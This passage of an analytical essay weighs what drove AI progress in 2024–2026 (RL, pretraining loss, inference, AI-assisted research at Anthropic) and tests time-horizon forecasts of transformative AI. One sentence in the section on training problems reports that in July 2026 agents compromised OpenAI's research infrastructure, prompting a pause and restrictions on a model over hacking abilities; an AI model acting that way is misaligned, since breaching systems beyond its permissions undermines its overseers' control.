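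The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Each doubling of the time horizon adds roughly 5 points, so this gain corresponds to 4.4 doublings, or a time horizon about 21 times as long. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly through a larger pretraining run, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o, less than half of o3's gain. If the earlier guesses are right that RL took about 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, improving a model in those years took far less compute through RL than through pretraining.

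Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, so he had a reason to pick examples where loss is misleading. But the losses are OpenAI's own figures, and Anthropic's score for GPT-4o is within two points of Epoch AI's.

The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 includes the effect of extra inference compute as well as more RL, because o1 reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI may also have changed its post-training data and methods. The 6.5-point gain from o1 to o3 is a cleaner comparison, because both models reason at length and OpenAI disclosed a tenfold increase in training compute.

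Ord credited longer reasoning with 63% to 92% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement over Sonnet 3.6 on three benchmarks. If the same shares applied to the 7 AECI points between the two models, better answers at the same length would account for only 0.6 to 2.6 points. But the gain from longer reasoning also depended on RL. Kaplan's figures are therefore strong evidence that the gains of 2024 and 2025 came after pretraining, but weaker evidence of how much RL would have achieved without longer reasoning.

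### Paying for longer answers

More inference compute explains a sudden jump better than years of faster progress. When developers first let models reason at length, scores rose at once. To get the same boost again, they would have to lengthen the answers by the same factor again. If answers started at 1,000 tokens and grew thirtyfold every year, the same factor as from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7, they would reach 27 million tokens after three years.

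Some models now write that much on very hard problems, but newer models also use far fewer tokens to reach a given result. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the tokens, which extra inference can't explain. Epoch AI's two lines show a jump and a steeper slope. A natural reading is that longer reasoning produced much of the jump, while improvements in the models themselves produced most of the slope.

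A model's inference bill can rise because the model is doing a bigger job. Rising bills therefore don't prove that developers are buying progress with inference, though they are often taken as proof. Suppose one model costs $5 to run on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor costs $80 to run on a task that takes a person 16 hours. The successor's bill is 16 times as high, but both models cost 5% as much as a person earning $100 an hour. Inference would be the main cause of progress if models could do the longer tasks only at a growing share of the human cost.

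The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement in AI research for the same money. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

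Six models each had up to $10,000 per run for operating costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no results that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so at larger budgets people were better value than even the best of these agents. Money for inference and experiments could not make up for what the models lacked in this case, though the cost of human work is very uncertain and stronger models have come out since the article appeared in July.

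### Pretraining picks up

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, giving the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

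METR fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one.

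A steady exponential in compute would not produce such a bend. In the usual scaling law for pretraining, loss depends on compute C as

L = E + A / C^α

where E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and α are constants. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year. A gap of 0.50 that shrinks by 10% a year falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.041 in the third. The loss should therefore fall more and more slowly, unless compute starts growing faster or the methods improve.

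The early part of the record was closer to a long pause than a steady decline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. For much of that time, OpenAI improved its products through RL on an old base model, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. On a single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76, loss falls by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice METR's slow rate and less than a third of its fast one. Some of the sevenfold difference between METR's rates therefore comes from comparing that pause with the rapid fall that ended it.

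In a footnote, Pachocki similarly attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments paying off, and only in smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If several years of research and new data centres happened to pay off together, the fast rate may not last once OpenAI has used up those gains.

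According to Mowshowitz, Ord's more basic worry is that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a company could lower this loss by putting more code into its pretraining data, without improving the model as much at other things.

It is also unclear whether the graph corrects for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token holds 5% more text, a model that predicts the text as well as before will have a 5% higher loss per token, or 0.956 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected switch would hide some of the early progress and so exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not cause the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

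Microsoft's result makes a fluke less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that companies eventually report bits per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

### What a lower loss is worth

Even a real fall in loss would not show how much it contributed to capability. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A good base model guarantees a certain level of capability, and RL can then take the model well beyond it.

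Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and added 10 AECI points. At that rate, the drop from 0.904 to Microsoft's 0.819 would add about 30 points. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162, only 12 points above GPT-5, which SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Better pretraining could therefore account for the whole 12-point gain, since its estimated effect is more than twice as large.

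That calculation is too crude to rule out a contribution from RL. It takes its rate from one pair of models, neither of which reasons at length, and a model that has already gained a lot from RL may gain less from a better base. But it does show that the loss fell enough in 2026 for pretraining to be a leading cause of OpenAI's progress. In 2024 and 2025 the loss had barely fallen, so pretraining could not explain the progress made in those years.

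The two causes also work together. In the experiments on models at different stages of pretraining, models with a lower loss usually scored higher after the same amount of RL. Pachocki goes further and sees RL mainly as a way to bring out abilities that the base model already has. Kaplan's comparison is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view. If GPT-4o's base model already had o3's abilities, its loss did not predict how much RL would bring out.

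Oddly, the sevenfold acceleration does not appear in the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in the autumn of 2026, a gain of 12 points in about a year, close to the earlier trend of 14. Perhaps pretraining took over just as the gains from RL were shrinking, or perhaps the index is a poor guide to recent progress, since it did not rise unusually fast in the year when models began to solve famous open problems.

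### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI research is a different kind of cause from RL, pretraining and inference. Those three are ways to make a model better, while researchers, human or AI, find improvements to all of them. If AI sped up Anthropic's work on RL, it would be correct to credit the result to both RL and AI.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They examined scores of unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

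Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

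*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This means 80% of the extra speed, not of all progress. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic has gained 0.9 times that rate in extra speed, and AI assistance accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, so AI contributes about 38% of the present pace.

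These figures depend on an acceleration that is hard to measure. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If the 80% share held across that range, AI would be adding between 0.08 times the old rate of progress, which is too small to notice, and 1.52 times, which is more than everything that had driven progress before.

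According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that its staff read their own hopes or fears into the data. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

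The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though METR calls them hard to interpret. Staff said the benefit came mainly from AI helping people, and that AI did little research by itself. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the NanoGPT speedrun, where 82 records made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% per record. The best agent working alone managed 1.5%. A tool that is weak by itself can still save a researcher a great deal of time, for instance by writing the code for an experiment.

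In its August note on discovery, METR found no clear acceleration in seven public measures of algorithmic progress, which is harder to reconcile with a doubling. Anthropic may be keeping its best methods private, or AI may help more with the engineering around a large model than with the algorithms those measures track.

### One speed-up per company

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation of METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace of improvement did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. That change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any unreleased models. METR may therefore have measured the same effect of large-scale RL that OpenAI's models had shown earlier.

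On this account, OpenAI set the pace after its own speed-up, and Anthropic later caught up and took the lead. The frontier has therefore not sped up twice, which would have made it four times as fast as in 2023. Nobody credits the 2024 speed-up to coding agents, which were still too weak to help much, so a company's progress can double in speed without AI doing any of the research.

METR's list of limitations, as translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the possibility that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. In that case, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models is consistent with this explanation.

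The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's account, though. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, and it scores 7 points higher than Sonnet 3.6 at nearly the same loss, according to Kaplan's figures. RL was therefore already raising Anthropic's scores eight months before the break that METR found. The account could still be right if Anthropic's RL became very large only later in the year. This is plausible, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and would soon spend far more.

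METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a sharp rise in Anthropic's RL compute. If RL was still a small part of the total, such a rise could have had no visible effect on total growth. METR saw separate figures for different kinds of training, so it may have good grounds to reject this explanation, but the public version of its report does not include them.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If large-scale RL simply reached Anthropic late, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI research is the main cause, the line should bend upwards as each model helps to build a better one. According to nostalgebraist, the scores have been roughly linear since the break, although the data are sparse and noisy. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased again recently. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish a straight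 line from a gentle curve.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because the staff doing the work say so and METR's researchers changed their minds after seeing the internal data. The 80% figure is much less well supported. OpenAI's chief scientist attributes only a small part of his company's acceleration to automation, and the public scores fit nostalgebraist's explanation about as well as METR's.

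### Ord's forecast, a year later

In late 2025, Ord expected that another 10 or 100 times as much RL might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which the easy gains from RL would be over. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. If a jump is the 6.5 points between o1 and o3, Astra is about two and a half jumps ahead of GPT-5. Although the ECI and AECI are not identical, Ord's guess about the size of the gains was close but slightly low.

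He was probably also right that companies could not keep making progress through RL compute as cheaply as before. From o1 to o3, performance rose 6.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Using that rate as k in the formula from the beginning, k · log₁₀(g), gives the number of points that RL compute alone would add each year.

| Growth in RL compute | Points a year at 6.5 per tenfold increase | Points a year at twice that rate |
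|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 5× a year | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 10× a year | 6.5 | 13 |
| 140× a year | 14 | 28 |

If RL compute now grows only as fast as total training compute, or 4- to 5-fold a year, it adds about 4 points a year at the rate measured from o1 to o3. That is less than a third of the 14 points a year the frontier has gained. RL compute would have had to grow about 140-fold every year to produce the whole gain.

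A disclosure from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train in total. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about twice that for the RL stage of Grok 4 alone, in the summer of 2025. If both numbers are right, Anthropic overtook Grok 4 with less RL compute than xAI had used a year earlier. Growth in RL compute at the frontier can't explain that, so much of the improvement must have come from better algorithms, data and training problems.

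Progress has not slowed so far, although Ord's argument could be read as predicting that it soon would. His calculation covered only RL, so OpenAI could still make up the difference with its first large fall in pretraining loss for years. Better RL methods may also have helped. Khatri and colleagues found a recipe with more than twice the slope of an older one, and at double the o1-to-o3 rate, compute growth of 5× a year would supply 9 of the 14 points. Measuring how much each contributed to the 2026 gains would require RL scaling curves for the newest models, but OpenAI's last public curve ends with o3.

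## Late 2026: From the curves to transformative capability

Transformative capability means AI that can do most expert work, AI research included, well enough to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts that place it within a few years often extend a trend, most famously METR's time horizon. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The time horizon of the best models will keep doubling at roughly its recent pace.
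2. A time horizon on METR's tasks shows what models can do in real jobs.
3. A model whose horizon reaches a particular length, such as a working month, has transformative capability.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8 doublings. The time horizon would reach a working month after 15 months, in May 2027, if it doubles every four months, or after 27 months, in the spring of 2028, if it doubles every seven.

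If each of the three premises has a 70% chance of being true, and they are independent, the whole argument has only a 34% chance of holding. But a premise can also be partly wrong, which would change the date but not the conclusion.

### Has the trend continued?

The trend has held so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to Astra's 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. The data are too weak to read much into the close match, since METR changed its tasks in between and its estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain.

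General indices show a similar pace. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 and 4.3 months, respectively.

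Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits her forecast from that January. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median, and by the autumn Astra had reached about 40 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". The habit is real, but OpenAI's 2018 compute trend held for years before it broke, and people who had extended it were badly wrong.

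### Power, chips, money and data

The compute trend broke because of its cost, so the same limits are worth checking again. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each limit would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
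| Power spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as data pass through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power and chips were the tightest limits. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, which is 400 times its estimate for Grok 4. If compute grew 5× a year, it would take 3.7 years to increase 400-fold. It would reach that level in the spring of 2029 if the growth is counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or in early 2030 if it is counted from mid-2026, when Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of.

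Money could run out sooner. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a run 400 times as large in 2029 would cost around $55 billion. A company could justify that cost only if it expected enormous revenue from the model.

On the trend above, the time horizon reaches a working month in 2027 or 2028, too soon for any of these limits to stop it. The limits matter much more if transformative capability needs a horizon of several years.

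Epoch AI made these estimates shortly before the first reasoning models came out, and RL changes some of them. Nearly half the cost of a run like MiMo-V2.6-Pro's goes to writing attempts, which can be done at many sites at once because each site only needs a copy of the model. RL therefore eases the limit on power at a single site. It also needs less new text, but a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty.

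### Problems that take a month

Developers have so far found ways to produce more problems, partly by having models write them, but agents still do this work badly. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training or testing models.

Long problems are also slow to attempt. If a model works ten times as fast as a person, one attempt at a 167-hour task takes 16.7 hours. Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley trained for only 200 RL steps, but if each step took that long, their run would last 139 days. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take about 20 years.

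Developers can shorten this by having some chips start new attempts while others train on earlier ones. They can also train on shorter tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones, which seems to have worked so far. If the skills stop carrying over, this limit would appear at the task lengths the extrapolation depends on, and more chips would not help much, because the steps of a single attempt have to happen in order.

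A developer may also choose to pause or restrict training. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs depended on and paused RL for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In August it tightened the rules for Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the RL work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the restrictions changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much compute it used.

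### Can AI research make up the difference?

If compute grows more slowly, better algorithms could keep progress going, and AI might find them. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. If this speedup multiplies the progress from other causes, it would offset a 40% fall in that progress, since 1.7 × 0.6 ≈ 1.

METR also looked for obstacles to progress at Anthropic. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. Twelve months covers most of the fast extrapolation to a working month, but only part of the slow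 one.

The most likely obstacle is compute for experiments. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even if running the agents had been free, the total would have fallen by only 10–30%. METR says its set-up probably ran more experiments than it needed, so a better one could do more with the same budget. But OpenAI also lists compute among the constraints on research, and expects it may matter more as other constraints ease.

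An internal OpenAI survey supports the same conclusion. Researchers answered separate questions about how much of their team's staff and how much of its compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of compute. These answers suggest they value the agents highly and would give up staff more readily than compute.

AI may also have contributed less than METR thinks. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the faster pace will last only as long as the inputs keep growing that quickly. METR was confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but growth in other inputs, such as staff and experiments, could have.

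### What agents finish at work

The second premise had no direct test until September, when OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. For the first report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded and to estimate how long the task would have taken a person. It left out cases with an unclear outcome.

In the November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that between March and October unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

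METR's time-horizon formula can convert these rates into rough horizons for real work. For the two groups, the calculation below uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Steepness, β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
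| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon for real work grew almost as fast as the one on METR's chart when measured at 50% success, but it hardly grew at 80%. The two results can differ because success came to depend less on the length of the task. One would expect this if some requests fail at any length, for instance because a researcher explained the task badly or a tool broke.

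The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data. They come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, and it was fitted to only two success rates, the minimum needed. If agents had succeeded on 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, with a doubling time of under five months.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

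Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the strongest case that the charts mislead. He compares OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with time horizons he projects from ECI scores. At 80% success, he gets about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than you would expect from the charts.

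Naam's 16 minutes matches the figure in the table partly by coincidence. He had more of OpenAI's data, and he raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

The other side of his comparison looks reasonable. Thirty-three times a 16-minute horizon is 8.8 hours. Astra's 50% horizon is around 40 hours, and the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put its 80% horizon at 8 to 10 hours.

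Much of the gap arises because METR's chart uses the working times of newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their code well. In METR's own small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the project. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those figures leaves a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 times. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a difference of this kind, of up to ten times, and that the forecasters who relied on its chart knew about it. This explanation does not remove the gap, because an AI that replaces experts has to compete with people who already know the job.

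The gap is also smaller at 50% success, where it has been fairly stable. In March, the chart showed 12 hours, compared with 51 minutes at OpenAI, a factor of 14. By October, the figures were 40 hours and 2.2 hours, a factor of 18. Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly therefore depends on the higher standard of reliability. That standard is more relevant for work that nobody will check, but its data are the weakest.

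Researchers also choose which tasks to hand to agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in those choices. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would exaggerate the improvement, or begun to trust agents with harder ones, which would hide some of it.

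An agent can also be useful without succeeding unaided. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, yet 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The need for intervention still matters for the forecast, because an assistant that needs correcting can't work faster than the people who correct it.

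In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further than Naam and argues that METR's measure is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points to differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself lists. For example, mistakes on the tasks seldom carry a penalty, and the tasks seldom require a model to use a limited resource well. These are good reasons to distrust the level of the curve. But success on real tasks at OpenAI at least doubled while the curve kept rising, so the curve does seem to track something that matters at work.

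### Work that no program can check

The limits of RL are a reason to expect the gap to persist. Newsroom America reports that RL is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction, than in coding and mathematics. Even within AI research, METR notes, developers may not learn how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on training.

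OpenAI's success rates only partly fit this. Its agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and answering technical questions (72%), but much worse at launching runs (35%) and writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but only 43% of work on research infrastructure. If ease of checking alone determined success, code should rank near the top and communication near the bottom.

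One explanation is that coding tasks are longer and have more ways to go wrong. Another is that the classifier accepts mediocre summaries but detects failed programs, in which case the rates for communication are too high. Either way, a checkable answer helps developers train a model but does not guarantee its reliability.

The weakness is clearer in judgement. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, some pretraining researchers described working out ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. The change is small and based on a few interviews, but it is in the part of the work that should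 be hardest to improve with RL.

### How long is long enough?

A working month is an arbitrary threshold for transformative capability. Marcus points out that software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years. A working year is 12 times as long and takes another 3.6 doublings, which adds 14 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used to base its forecasts on METR's chart. Its model predicted when companies would have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

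They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If an engineer works 1.5 times as fast with AI, successive doublings of the extra 0.5 would raise the speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times. Uplift is more closely connected to automation than task length is, but it depends on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are often wrong.

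METR's study of agents' spending suggests a clearer threshold. Agents still fall behind people when budgets are large, because they run out of ideas sooner. METR notes that if agents stopped falling behind across all of frontier AI research, many existing definitions would count that research as automated.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November, soon after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to transformative capability as defined here.

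All of them now expect the first milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |
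| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic and the first depends directly on METR's estimate. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the 1.7 in the first row could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6.

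The forecasters' own models had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. A result this surprising may mean that the model, the measurement, or both were wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly take it as evidence against their model and say their search for what went wrong is preliminary. Someone who put more weight on measurement error would change their forecast in the same direction, but by less.

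In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision is March 2028. It says it met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

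These forecasts do not require a time horizon of any particular length, so Naam's critique can't refute them on its own. OpenAI's data are still relevant, because a company whose agents fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026 would have to improve its agents very quickly to do without its researchers by the end of 2027.

### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, think forecasters should track adoption rather than benchmarks, because adoption will set the pace of economic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign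 buildings and production around them.

If AI doubled what people produce in a tenth of their working hours and changed nothing else, total output would rise by 10%. That is a large gain, but far from an industrial revolution. Larger gains require AI in the other nine-tenths, where the obstacles include regulation, liability and the need to trust the results. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who doubt AI will cause an upheaval tend to look at markets, while those who expect one listen to people in the industry.

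Much of the dispute is about when AI will be able to do most expert work and when most employers will let it. The first could happen years before the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the two can't be separated neatly, because people learn whether a system is reliable only by using it in real conditions. The difference between METR's chart and OpenAI's records is an example.

AI research is the hardest case for them, because adoption there is fast. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. An AI company needs nobody else's permission to automate its own research, and it can use the results at once. If AI research is enough to produce much more capable systems, slow adoption elsewhere will delay their effects on the economy but not their development. It will delay both if the systems also need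 long practice in hospitals, courts and factories.

### Which assumption matters most

Each assumption changes the extrapolation by a calculable amount. The starting point is again 3.8 doublings, from 12 hours to a working month.

| Change to the assumptions | Extra doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 was really at 5 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
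| 80% success instead of 50% | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
| A working year instead of a month | 3.6 | 14 months | 25 months |
| Real work is 30 times harder | 4.9 | 20 months | 34 months |

The thirtyfold gap has the largest effect. It raises the number of doublings needed from 3.8 to 8.7, which moves the date from May 2027 to around the start of 2029 on the fast trend, or from spring 2028 to March 2031 on the slow one. Adding the stricter threshold and the higher success rate brings the total to 14.3 doublings, which moves the date to late 2030 on the fast trend or mid-2034 on the slow one.

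So if the exponential continues, even someone who accepts all of these objections should expect a year-long horizon in real work, at 80% success, within about eight years. A constant gap only delays exponential growth, and Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is just seven doublings.

A slower growth rate would delay the date far more, and OpenAI's data are consistent with one. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October 2026, which is 6.2 doublings short of a working month. If it doubled every five months, it would get there in May 2029. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes, which is 9.3 doublings short. It would reach a working month in August 2030 if it also doubled every five months, but not until about 2041 at the 19-month doubling time calculated from March to October.

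The 2041 date extrapolates seven months of data over more than 14 years, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. But the 11-year gap between the two dates is larger than any row of the table can account for, and it comes entirely from how fast agents become reliable at ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have only just begun to publish the data needed to measure that rate, and Anthropic has not published anything as detailed.
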